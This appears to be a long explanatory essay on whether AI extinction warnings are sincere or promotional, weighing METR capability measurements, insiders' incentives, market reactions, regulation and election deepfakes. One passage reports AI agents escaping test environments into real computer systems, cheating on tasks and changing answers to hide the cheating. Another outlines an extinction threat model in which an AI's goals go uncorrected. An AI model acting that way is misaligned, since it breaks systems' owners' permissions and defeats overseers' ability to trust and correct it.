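The best-known measurements come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that times skilled people on tasks such as debugging code and training small AI models, then gives the same tasks to AI agents. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

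That figure is easy to misuse, because the tasks have answers that a program can check and the horizon marks a 50% success rate. METR also tried tasks that call for judgement. When it asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Their test designs had still improved, from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar". Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models did worse on them.

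Results from ordinary work are lower too. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its agents finished without help an estimated 46% of the research tasks its staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared such company data with extrapolations from METR's chart, using the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. The extrapolated lengths were 33 times what OpenAI observed and 41 times what Google observed. Someone who says AI can now do any 27-hour job is therefore exaggerating, although METR is not.

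The growth looks solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a consistent error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

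Governments also test models. The United Kingdom set up the AI Security Institute in 2023, and in December 2025 the institute summarised two years of work on more than 30 systems in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It found an "extraordinary pace of development", with some systems rivalling or surpassing human experts. The government said in the institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) that the purpose was to cut through "hype and misinformation".

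Neither body is fully independent of the industry. The AI companies give METR free computing credits, though no money, as The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) explains, and its co-founder Beth Barnes used to work at OpenAI. The companies can also restrict what outsiders publish. In November 2026 METR examined how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses the redactions and adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore cannot fully check METR's assessment of Anthropic's claims.

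Even so, someone who warns that AI can break into computers or do much of a programmer's job can cite tests by people who don't sell such systems. The claim that belief in powerful AI rests on advertising is therefore no longer credible.

### From capable machines to extinction

None of these tests measures the chance that AI will kill everyone. METR's own staff, who worked in the same office with the same data, disagreed about how likely an intelligence explosion was to begin in 2026. When a reporter asked them that April, their answers ranged from less than 1% to around 10%, The Star reported.

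Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two conclusions that people drew from the assessment of Anthropic. One is that AI will soon do all the work of AI research. The other is that progress will then speed up until it produces superintelligence. For the second to happen, a feedback loop has to sustain itself:

- better AI supplies more research labour;
- more labour increases the total research effort;
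- more effort produces better AI.

The loop could stall in the middle because researchers need computing power for their experiments, and a million automated scientists sharing too few chips would spend much of their time waiting. Davidson became much more confident that full automation was near, but only moderately more confident in an explosion, and called it "far from inevitable".

Mowshowitz (2026) goes further in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He summarises METR as finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the speed-up. He adds that a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (RSI) less than a year away, and that if it comes so quickly, one would expect it to be "likely to cause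 everyone to die". Mowshowitz presents this as conditional and lists ways the forecast could fail. But the step from fast research to universal death depends on things METR did not measure.

Getting from METR's results to extinction by this route would require five things. Companies would have to fully automate AI research. The automated research would have to produce superintelligence. That system would have to pursue something people do not want. People would have to fail to correct or stop it. And the outcome would have to be death or permanent subjection rather than a lesser disaster.

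If someone gives each of the five steps a 60% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is about 8%. At 80% per step, it is about 33%. These numbers are only illustrative and leave out other routes, such as engineered diseases. But they show how two people can accept every result METR has published, disagree modestly about what comes next, and reach very different conclusions.

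#### Can a language model have goals?

Seymour disputes the step about what an AI system would pursue. In his view, a language model is a fixed mathematical function that people run repeatedly, and it no more has goals of its own than a thermostat does. Researchers may say that it "wants" something because this helps them predict its output, but the want only describes a regularity and cannot cause anything. He accuses believers of mistaking the description for a real inner force, which they then imagine producing further goals, such as self-preservation.

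Events in the summer of 2026 pose a problem for this argument. PBS reported that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed, within about a week of each other, that some of their models had got out of test environments and into real computer systems without permission. According to *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, the agents escaped to cheat on tasks they had been given and changed their answers to hide the cheating. Whether or not the agents had goals in a philosophical sense, they found ways around obstacles, which a thermostat does not do. If such agents disabled a hospital's computers, the harm would not depend on whether they had an inner life.

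Seymour's caution is more useful against the stronger claim that a system will form a lasting aim of its own and conceal it for years. The agents used forbidden means to complete tasks that people had set. This is evidence that safeguards fail and that systems do harmful things nobody asked for, but it is weaker evidence for the stronger claim, which needs additional arguments beyond the number of break-ins.

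#### How much a probability claims

Hubinger said "greater than 10 percent", and labelled this a personal view. The figure is not new. Nolan notes that in a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad, and 10% when the question was about losing control of advanced systems. The respondents could be wrong, but their answers show that Hubinger did not make up an unusual number shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public.

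Coxon predicts that AI systems will soon be able to "hack anything" and "revolutionise any field overnight". Critics can fairly call this exaggerated, because "anything" and "any field" allow no exceptions, and neither METR nor the AI Security Institute has measured capabilities that broad. Hubinger's estimate is harder to attack because it is a probability, which is a weaker claim than a definite prediction. A critic would have to show that the evidence favours a much lower figure, and Seymour's argument about goals does not show that.

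### Who is paid to worry

Some extinction warnings come from people with something to sell, but many of the best-known people who give them have weaker ties to AI companies or none. If the warnings were a sales technique, one would expect them to come mostly from the first group.

| Who gave the warning | Tie to AI companies at the time |
|---|---|
| Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis | Ran OpenAI and Google DeepMind |
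| Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks | Employees of Anthropic |
| Jacob Coxon | Had just left Anthropic; still owned equity in OpenAI |
| Joe Benton | Had left Anthropic's safety team two weeks earlier to join METR |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Left Google in May 2023 in order to speak freely |
| Yoshua Bengio | University professor and founder of a non-profit |

Coxon left Anthropic after four months, giving up the equity he would have received after six, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. He could still gain from a rise in OpenAI's value, but accusing OpenAI of gambling with people's lives is unlikely to raise it. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) agrees with Coxon that humanity may not survive the arrival of superintelligence, and blames competition for every leading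 company's neglect of safety.

Bengio is the clearest counterexample. He teaches at the University of Montreal and shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton. His non-profit, LawZero, has received 300 million Canadian dollars from the governments of Canada and Germany (The Korea Times, *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio*, 2026). In an open letter to researchers, Bengio (2026) urged those who care about safety to leave the leading companies. He also said that Altman, Hassabis and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had often spoken about the risk without doing enough to address it.

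Bengio does have interests, since LawZero is trying to build safe AI, hopes to raise billions more, and would struggle to do so if nobody thought AI was dangerous. Vinsel's complaint about academics who live on grants for studying frightening technologies could apply to him. But wanting public research money is different from wanting to sell Claude or ChatGPT. Bengio also keeps asking AI companies' staff to resign, which a critic who accuses him of advertising for those companies has to explain.

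Self-interest can also make people play down a danger. Bengio says he dismissed colleagues' warnings for years because he could not face the thought that his life's work might do harm, which he calls motivated reasoning. He changed his mind because he concluded from ChatGPT that the field had come much further than he had assumed. In that sense an AI company did influence him, but through a product he was unusually well qualified to judge.

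### What good faith does to the charge

Seymour accepts that Coxon and Hubinger "really believe all they say in good faith". Rushkoff conceded nearly the same about the signatories of the extinction statement in 2023: "They mean well. Most of them."

The concession rules out the simplest version of the charge, in which insiders invent a danger to raise a share price. It is also hard to reconcile with the summary under Jacobin's headline, which explains that when insiders warn of extinction, "they mean that their own work is maximally important". If they are speaking in good faith, they mean that AI might kill everyone. Seymour also calls Hubinger's post "officially sanctioned, even approved", but Hubinger gave the estimate as his own, and Marks said he was not writing on Anthropic's behalf. Axios reported that many people took Hubinger's post for a communications blunder.

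Sincere people can still be wrong for reasons connected with their jobs. Someone who expects AI to transform the world is more likely to apply to Anthropic than someone who thinks it is a fad, so agreement among the staff may partly reflect who joined. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) argues that it would be reckless to dismiss insiders, because they see models the public has not yet seen. That is a good reason to trust them about what the models can do, but a weaker reason to trust them about whether governments will react in time or whether a superintelligent system would want to harm anyone, because seeing unreleased models does not answer those questions.

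Seymour has a better argument, which assumes the warnings are sincere. He says people build a machine they think might kill everyone because "the risk is the justification". They reason that if someone is going to build superintelligence, conscientious people should do it before careless ones do. This would persuade only someone who truly believed in the danger, and Coxon says many of Anthropic's staff do. On Seymour's account, sincere fear keeps talented people working at the company and gives it a reason to race.

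That claim is about the warnings' effects, and it could be true even if the danger is real. Seymour has a much weaker case against the warnings as statements about AI. Their general picture of AI did not originate with the companies, outsiders have confirmed much of its account of present systems, and the evidence neither proves nor refutes the inference to extinction. His case for calling the warnings a sales pitch therefore depends mainly on whether they have brought the companies more money, staff or favourable laws than they would otherwise have had.

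## Whether extinction warnings help AI companies

An AI company whose staff warn of extinction might have done just as well if they had kept quiet, so its success doesn't prove that the warnings helped.

Critics have suggested four ways extinction warnings could help AI companies, and each would leave different evidence. The warnings could persuade investors and customers that AI is powerful, attract staff, lead to rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow, or draw attention away from the harm AI does now.

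| How a warning might help | What we would see if it did | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| It advertises power | People who hear a warning think AI products can do more, and pay more for the products or the shares | Companies play down the danger when they are selling |
| It recruits staff | Applicants give the danger as a reason for joining, and companies that warn hire more easily than similar ones that don't | Staff leave because of the danger |
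| It brings in rules that burden small rivals | Companies that warn lobby for expensive rules covering everyone | They lobby against such rules, or the rules cover only the largest companies |
| It distracts from present harms | People, reporters and legislators care less about those harms after hearing about extinction | Concern about both rises together |

### Selling danger to investors and customers

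In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model it considered too dangerous to release in full. It released the model in stages over the rest of the year. According to *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, the decision came from OpenAI's policy team under Jack Clark, while Dario Amodei led the researchers who built the model. Both men later helped found Anthropic, which withheld Mythos in 2026 for similar reasons.

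GPT-2 is an early case of a company drawing attention to a model by calling it dangerous, although OpenAI was worried about misuse, such as automated fake news, rather than extinction. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, but nobody has shown that the warning influenced the decision, and an investor on that scale can ask to see the technology. A cautious developer would also have released the model in stages, so we cannot infer from the release whether OpenAI wanted safety, publicity or both.

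If talk of extinction sold AI, the people with the most AI to sell should be doing a lot of it. In December 2024 nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms, yet Musk was the only serving head of a big technology company who had said explicitly that AI could threaten humanity's existence. Most of the others dismissed the idea or avoided it:

- Satya Nadella of Microsoft told WIRED in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AGI showing up.
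- Mark Zuckerberg, asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, answered "more hysterical".
- Jeff Bezos, Amazon's chairman, called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018.
- Jensen Huang, whose company makes most of the chips used to train large models, compared AI to a microwave oven in a 2023 New Yorker profile.

Sundar Pichai of Google was a partial exception, saying in 2023 that humanity might at some point lose control of the technology. Zuckerberg was the most opposed to such warnings. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, he invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to get him to tone down his warnings, because he didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do the world harm.

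One could reply that Microsoft and Amazon were already famous, whereas a start-up with nothing to sell needs the attention. In that case a start-up's warnings should fade as it finds customers, and for a while Altman's did. In 2015 he joked that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that there would be "great companies" in the meantime. By November 2023 he was saying that he didn't think we would all go extinct, and his 2024 essay "The Intelligence Age" did not mention extinction. But he and Amodei were warning loudly again in September 2026, when both companies had plenty of customers. (Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, as critics pointed out.)

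#### What investors said and did

Some people in finance think the warnings help AI companies. In Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026), published two days after Coxon resigned, Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence argued that a dangerous technology forces companies and governments to spend money defending themselves, which makes AI something they must buy. He said the attention was "what you want" before a share sale.

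Singh's argument works best for dangers that customers can pay to reduce, such as hacking, but they cannot buy protection from human extinction. Others interviewed by Axios saw no benefit. Naveen Sarma, an analyst at S&P, said that the end of civilisation does not come up in his meetings. The investor Paul Kedrosky reported a worry that the talk could backfire by prompting the White House to take a stake in the company. None of them described anyone buying shares because of a warning.

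A few days later, on Monday 14 September, AI-linked shares fell sharply in early Asian trading after Amodei, Altman and other executives called for AI development to slow down, according to Reuters' *AI-linked Asian stocks slump after top lab CEOs call for slowing down* (2026). Free Press Journal's *AI Stocks Tumble In Asian Markets* lists the technology investor SoftBank and several chipmakers among the losers. In the United States, some shares fell while others such as Microsoft's rose, and the main indexes edged lower, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Leaders Are Calling for a Slowdown* (2026).

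If investors had heard the warnings simply as an advertisement for powerful products, chipmakers' shares should have risen. They fell, but that may have had nothing to do with fears about AI's dangers, because the executives had also proposed building AI more slowly, which would mean fewer chip orders. Anthropic's own shares were not yet trading.

Alarming claims can move share prices. Axios reported in *AI "hot takes" are becoming a market risk* (2026) that after a "doomsday memo" about AI in February 2026, shares in the companies it mentioned, including DoorDash, Uber and Mastercard, fell by 4% or more. Investors thought AI might damage these businesses, so their losses do not show that AI companies gained.

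#### Anthropic's share sale

Anthropic went public in November 2026, ten weeks after Coxon and Hubinger had talked about the end of humanity. It had planned to charge $70 to $78 a share but charged $83, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion (Inquisitr, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range*, 2026). The sale raised $81.3 billion, a record for an IPO (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). The shares closed their first day at just over $97, up 17% (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

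The warnings did not scare investors away, but that doesn't mean the warnings attracted them. Anthropic's revenue was nearly $17 billion in the third quarter, about 45% more than in the second, and that alone would explain much of investors' enthusiasm.

A company that wants to sell shares in the United States must file a prospectus, called an S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Anthropic wrote in its S-1 that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a disaster (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Risk factors took up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's (Ortutay 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). They ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's (Mills 2026,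 *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

This disclosure is poor evidence that extinction warnings are a sales technique, even though it looks like the most extravagant one yet. The law requires companies to disclose risks, and a thorough list helps protect them if shareholders sue. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, so leaving the subject out would have been strange, and perhaps legally unwise.

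Anthropic had more choice about the rest of its pitch. In their letter to shareholders, the founders used the danger to recommend Anthropic, writing that they had started the company largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and "avoid its dangers". But in the video for investors, Amodei promised "an age of miracles" if things go well and mentioned the risks as something to manage. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the filing treats existential risk only briefly and plays the danger down "quite a lot" because Anthropic wants to sound like a normal company.

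Coxon made a similar observation about the press in a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), writing that many executives and senior researchers soften their language in public "to sound sensible". They would have no reason to do that if they believed that fear sold their product. Anthropic seems to find a moderate amount of danger useful because it gives people a reason to prefer a careful company, but finds a large amount embarrassing.

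### Recruiting staff

The argument about recruitment is more convincing. Seymour explains that frightened people build AI because they think careful builders are better than careless ones, which is also a good reason to take a job at Anthropic. The founders make the same appeal in their letter. Someone who thought AI was an ordinary software business might prefer to work somewhere else.

But fear also leads some employees to quit AI companies. Coxon and Benton both left Anthropic over the danger, and Bengio wants others to do the same. Anthropic told investors that it might fail to keep key staff, although most companies tell investors this.

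To measure the overall effect, researchers would need to know how many people accept job offers at companies that warn of extinction, how many accept at similar companies that don't, and what reasons they give. They would also have to allow for pay, which is very high at all the leading companies. Without such figures, the only evidence is personal accounts. These make it likely that warnings have brought Anthropic some staff who would not otherwise have joined, but they don't show whether it gained more people than it lost.

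### More regulation or less?

Critics disagree about what the companies want from governments. Some, including Luccioni and LaCroix, suspect that they want expensive safety rules that would shut out smaller competitors. Others think the warnings help companies avoid rules. Companies could do both at different times, but the same law cannot be evidence for both claims.

Some evidence supports the first suspicion. At the May 2023 Senate hearing where Marcus spoke, Altman proposed that the government license the most powerful AI models, and a company with many lawyers can get a licence more easily. But he also said that the rules should not hold back smaller companies.

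AI companies mostly opposed binding regulation when it was close to becoming law. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have required developers to guard against catastrophic harm. It applied mainly to models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it would have burdened large companies more than small start-ups. Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, from a forum for effective altruists, contains an allegation that Anthropic also tried to weaken the bill, New York's RAISE Act and European rules while publicly presenting itself as a supporter of regulation. If so, Anthropic was resisting the kind of law that its own warnings would justify.

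#### AlgorithmWatch's case

The fullest argument that the warnings help companies escape regulation comes from Nicolas Kayser-Bril, head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decision-making. *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) begins in December 1953, when the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to respond to evidence against smoking by asking for more research. Most industries have since copied this tactic. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives do something new by claiming that their products could one day wipe out civilisation, which directs attention away from what the products are doing now. Even the nuclear industry always played down the risk of catastrophe.

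Kayser-Bril's evidence is a sequence of events. When the European Commission discussed the risks of AI in 2021, it did not mention the collapse of society. In March 2023, politicians negotiating the European Union's AI Act were talking about discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information. The pause letter then appeared, and the extinction statement followed in May. Musk and some other executives signed the pause letter but did not pause any work. That September the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction statement in a speech and moments later praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. A few months later, Kayser-Bril writes, she pushed to water down much of the AI Act.

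The sequence is suggestive, and Musk's behaviour deserves suspicion because he launched his own AI company within months of signing the letter. But von der Leyen could have had other reasons, such as French and German worries about holding back their own AI start-ups. Alarm about powerful AI also led to some stricter rules, since the final AI Act gave developers of the most capable general-purpose models duties that were not in the Commission's 2021 proposal.

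Kayser-Bril doubts that the executives planned the strategy together. He thinks they more likely saw how well the story worked and kept telling it. To test this, one could compare what the companies told legislators in private with what they said in public. If they used the fear of extinction to argue against rules on discrimination or deepfakes, their letters and meeting minutes should show it.

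### Distraction from present harms

Kayser-Bril's argument depends partly on the idea that people who worry about extinction worry less about everything else. *Nature* made the same complaint in a 2023 editorial, asking people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday "when AI poses risks today". The subject had by then reached the White House and 10 Downing Street, as *Big bang, low bar* observes.

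In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the idea in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI threatening humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style wouldn't affect the responses.

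Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years, and how large their impact would be, though not every study included all three ratings. If reading about extinction distracts people from immediate harms, those who read about it should have rated these harms lower than the control group did.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Difference from control group | Clear after correction? |
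|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| Capability | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | No |
| Capability | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | No |
| Impact | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | Borderline |
| Impact | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | No |
| Likelihood | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | No |

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and with so many tests a few will look significant by chance. Only one of the seven differences points towards distraction, and it did not reappear in the larger third study. In every group of that study, people also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

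Hoes and Gilardi do not seem to have been looking for a result that would help people who warn of extinction. Hoes's announcement of their paper, quoted in *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, calls the fear "sci-fi doom".

The experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction does not make ordinary people dismiss bias or job losses. They are weaker evidence about politicians and editors, who must divide limited parliamentary time and front-page space among dangers that a survey participant can simply rate as equally serious. Hoes qualified her claim in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that the discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. Researchers could study legislators by counting hearings, questions and amendments on each kind of risk before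 and after the spring of 2023.

Extinction warnings might also distract the companies' opponents. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public campaigns, partly because people avoid thinking about death and cannot connect the danger to their own lives. It argues that concern grows when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health, citing a test of messages on 1,063 people. A campaign that spends its money on extinction warnings may therefore put less pressure on AI companies than it could. The paper dates from November 2025, before Coxon's resignation put extinction on the front pages.

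### What the warnings cost

Any benefit from warnings must be weighed against the trouble they cause. Anthropic told investors that its public positions and its executives' statements had drawn criticism from "influential political figures" and might continue to do so. It warned that it could face investigations, selective enforcement, worse treatment in government contracts and trouble with staff visas (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). President Trump had mocked Amodei in September as a "perfect little angel". Anthropic still expects to keep speaking out on AI policy.

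The filing also mentions the possible return of export controls and an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer-protection law. A company that describes its product as a potential catastrophe should expect questions from regulators. But even without warnings of extinction, regulators would have reason to investigate AI companies after this year's break-ins by AI agents.

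Anthropic's most expensive political fight is with the Pentagon, which has labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic told investors that customers might delay purchases or demand extra guarantees as a result. The dispute began when Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. It shows that restrictions on use can be costly, but Anthropic's extinction warnings did not cause it.

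These drawbacks make it harder to believe that the warnings are simply a marketing plan. But they don't prove that the warnings lose money overall, because a company can annoy the president and still impress its customers.

### The missing experiment

The criti-hype charge rests partly on two easily confused claims, that warnings make people think AI is more powerful and that this belief helps companies sell it.

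Hoes and Gilardi have some evidence for the first. People who read the extinction headlines rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Participants rated how likely AI was to cause "or be capable of causing" each outcome, so the ratings mixed ability with probability. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a larger shift after a more intensive warning, a talk and discussion at Harvard. The audience's median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%. But these people had chosen to attend a talk about AI risk, and the study had no comparison group of people who didn't attend.

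A customer wants to know whether AI can do useful work, and here the evidence points the other way. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, were mainly studying whether it matters if writers describe AI in human terms. They also gave 97 people excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risk and asked for their views before and afterwards. To judge the results they used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data:

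- The data favoured a change in views of AI's effect on society by about 147,000 to 1, and the views became more negative.
- They favoured a change in confidence in safety testing by about 37 to 1, and confidence fell.
- They favoured *no* change, by 7 to 1, on a combined measure of whether AI would match, replace or be preferable to people such as doctors and teachers.

So the readers thought worse of AI without expecting it to do more of people's work, which is the opposite of what an advertiser would want. But the sample was small, and the combined measure covered both preference and ability, so opposite shifts in the two could have cancelled out.

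We found no experiment that tests whether extinction warnings make people more willing to buy AI products or shares, and no market study that separates the effect of such warnings from that of other news, though both kinds of study would be feasible.

An experimenter could recruit people who buy software for their employers and show them all the same description and test results for a new AI model. One group would read nothing else. The second would also read an extinction warning from the company, the third would read the same warning from an independent critic, and the fourth would read an ordinary boast, as a baseline for normal advertising. Everyone would then estimate how many of 100 office tasks the model could complete, with a prize for accuracy, and divide a real budget between that model and other products.

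If the warnings work as advertising, the second and third groups should give higher estimates and spend more than the first. If those two groups give higher estimates but spend less, the warnings make people believe AI is powerful without helping to sell it. The third group matters most here because criti-hype concerns outside critics.

The experiment would have to be fairly large. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5% significance threshold, each group needs about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*² people. For a small effect, *d* = 0.1, that is 1,568 people per group, or about 6,300 in all.

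For share prices, economists could use an event study. They would first work out how a company's shares usually move with the market, then subtract the expected movement from the actual one:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α is the shares' usual daily return when the market is flat, and β is how strongly they respond to market movements. Suppose α is zero, β is 1.5 and the market rises by 1% on the day of a warning. The shares should rise by 1.5%, so if they rise by 4%, the market doesn't explain the other 2.5 percentage points. One such day would prove little, but an average over dozens of warnings might be informative. Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, economists can begin collecting the data. They would have to leave out warnings issued with a product announcement, as the one about Mythos was, because the share price would also reflect what investors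 thought of the product.

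## Claims that generative AI can manipulate anyone

After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, some critics who had accused social media of controlling minds made similar claims about generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound and video. They warned that chatbots would talk people into almost anything. Others expected deepfakes, realistic fake images and recordings made with AI, to decide elections. Because chatbots can respond to what people say, the weak results for targeted advertising do not settle whether these critics were right.

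### What the critics predicted

Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, the campaigners behind *The Social Dilemma*, run the non-profit Center for Humane Technology. On 9 March 2023 they spoke to leading technologists at a private gathering in San Francisco, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *The A.I. Dilemma*. They described language models as humanity's second contact with AI, after social media, and Raskin said "2024 will be the last human election".

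By the phrase, Raskin meant that people would still stand for office after 2024, but that "whoever has the greater compute power will win". He expected AI to write the campaign messages, test them on the whole population and run bots that befriended voters over several years to persuade them. The forecast is therefore about elections in 2028 and later, so the 2024 elections cannot refute it.

Raskin also described an imaginary program called AlphaPersuade, named after AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. He said AlphaGo had become better than any human by playing against itself. In AlphaPersuade, two AI systems would each try to get the other to say nice things about a secret topic. Raskin said this was possible with existing technology and that the winner would become "better than any known human at persuasion".

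Later that month, the pair and the historian Yuval Noah Harari published a New York Times essay, *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* (Harari, Harris and Raskin, 2023). They asked what life would be like with a nonhuman intelligence that could exploit the mind's weaknesses "with superhuman efficiency". They added that by 2028 the American presidential race "might no longer be run by humans", a more cautious version of Raskin's forecast.

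Harari developed the idea alone that April in *AI has hacked the operating system of human civilization*, an essay in The Economist that Ynet republished. He argued that laws, money and religions are all made of language, so a machine that masters language can gain access to everything built on it. He predicted that AI would "hone its messages so precisely" that it could change people's opinions, and wrote that it had just gained the ability to "mass-produce intimate relationships with millions of people". His example was Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who lost his job after claiming that a chatbot was sentient. Harari thought the claim was probably false, but asked what else AI could get people to do if it could get them to risk their jobs.

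Gary Marcus dismissed talk of imminent AGI but was alarmed about misinformation. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, he warned that the new AI systems would produce persuasive lies on an unprecedented scale and that outsiders would use them to affect elections.

As the 2024 elections approached, Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, compared deepfakes of politicians to "an atomic bomb" that could change how people vote, according to Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic*. The computer scientist Hany Farid was also worried, but less sure of the size of the danger. In an August 2024 debate, *Will AI-Generated Misinformation Impact the Results of the 2024 Presidential Election?* (Farid and McIsaac, 2024), he was certain that AI misinformation would affect the election but wrote that "we don't know how significant the effect will be".

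Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru have criticized language models for years, but nobody can fairly accuse them of exaggerating AI's powers of persuasion, because they generally deny that the systems are powerful.

### Deepfakes in the elections of 2024

Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI would not set off a wave of political misinformation. After the American election, they checked this prediction in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2024) by reviewing every case in a WIRED database of AI use in that year's elections around the world.

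In 39 of the 78 cases, nobody was trying to deceive voters. Venezuelan journalists used AI newsreaders to avoid government reprisals, and a Californian candidate with laryngitis used an AI clone of his voice to read out messages he typed. For each of the 39 deceptive cases, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that a similar fake made without AI, for example by a voice actor or photo editor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. One video in the database turned out to use a hired stage actor and no AI.

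People who want to mislead voters often don't use AI. In India, someone cut the word "not" from a video of the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi, so that he seemed to predict his opponent's victory. The News Literacy Project, which catalogued false claims about the American election, found such "cheap fakes" seven times as often as AI-generated material.

The most famous deepfake of the year was a phone call in which a copy of President Biden's voice told people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. Up to 20,000 voters received it. The New Orleans street magician who made the recording said it took 20 minutes and cost $1, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*. The political consultant who hired him faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an impersonator could have recorded the same message. No one knows whether the call stopped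 anyone from voting.

Their review has gaps. WIRED could list only the fakes that somebody had noticed, and Kapoor and Narayanan concede that many entries may be missing. The German Marshall Fund's list, which began earlier, has 133 entries. The price of copying one fake is also a poor guide to what a campaign would pay for ten thousand different ones, or for a private conversation with every voter. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* describes an effort to collect material directly from campaigns, partly because reporters focus on fakes of national politicians and might miss local races.

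The predicted flood of AI misinformation did not come. Kapoor and Narayanan think the alarmists looked at the supply of misinformation and ignored the demand for it. People readily accept false stories that fit what they already believe, and crude fakes are good enough for that. Extra fakes mostly compete for the attention of the same partisans. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) offers a different explanation, that influencers and political consultants often make their use of AI obvious because hiding it could bring legal trouble or ruin their reputations. If fear of the law is holding people back, weaker enforcement could bring more deception, whereas a lack of demand would persist regardless of the law.

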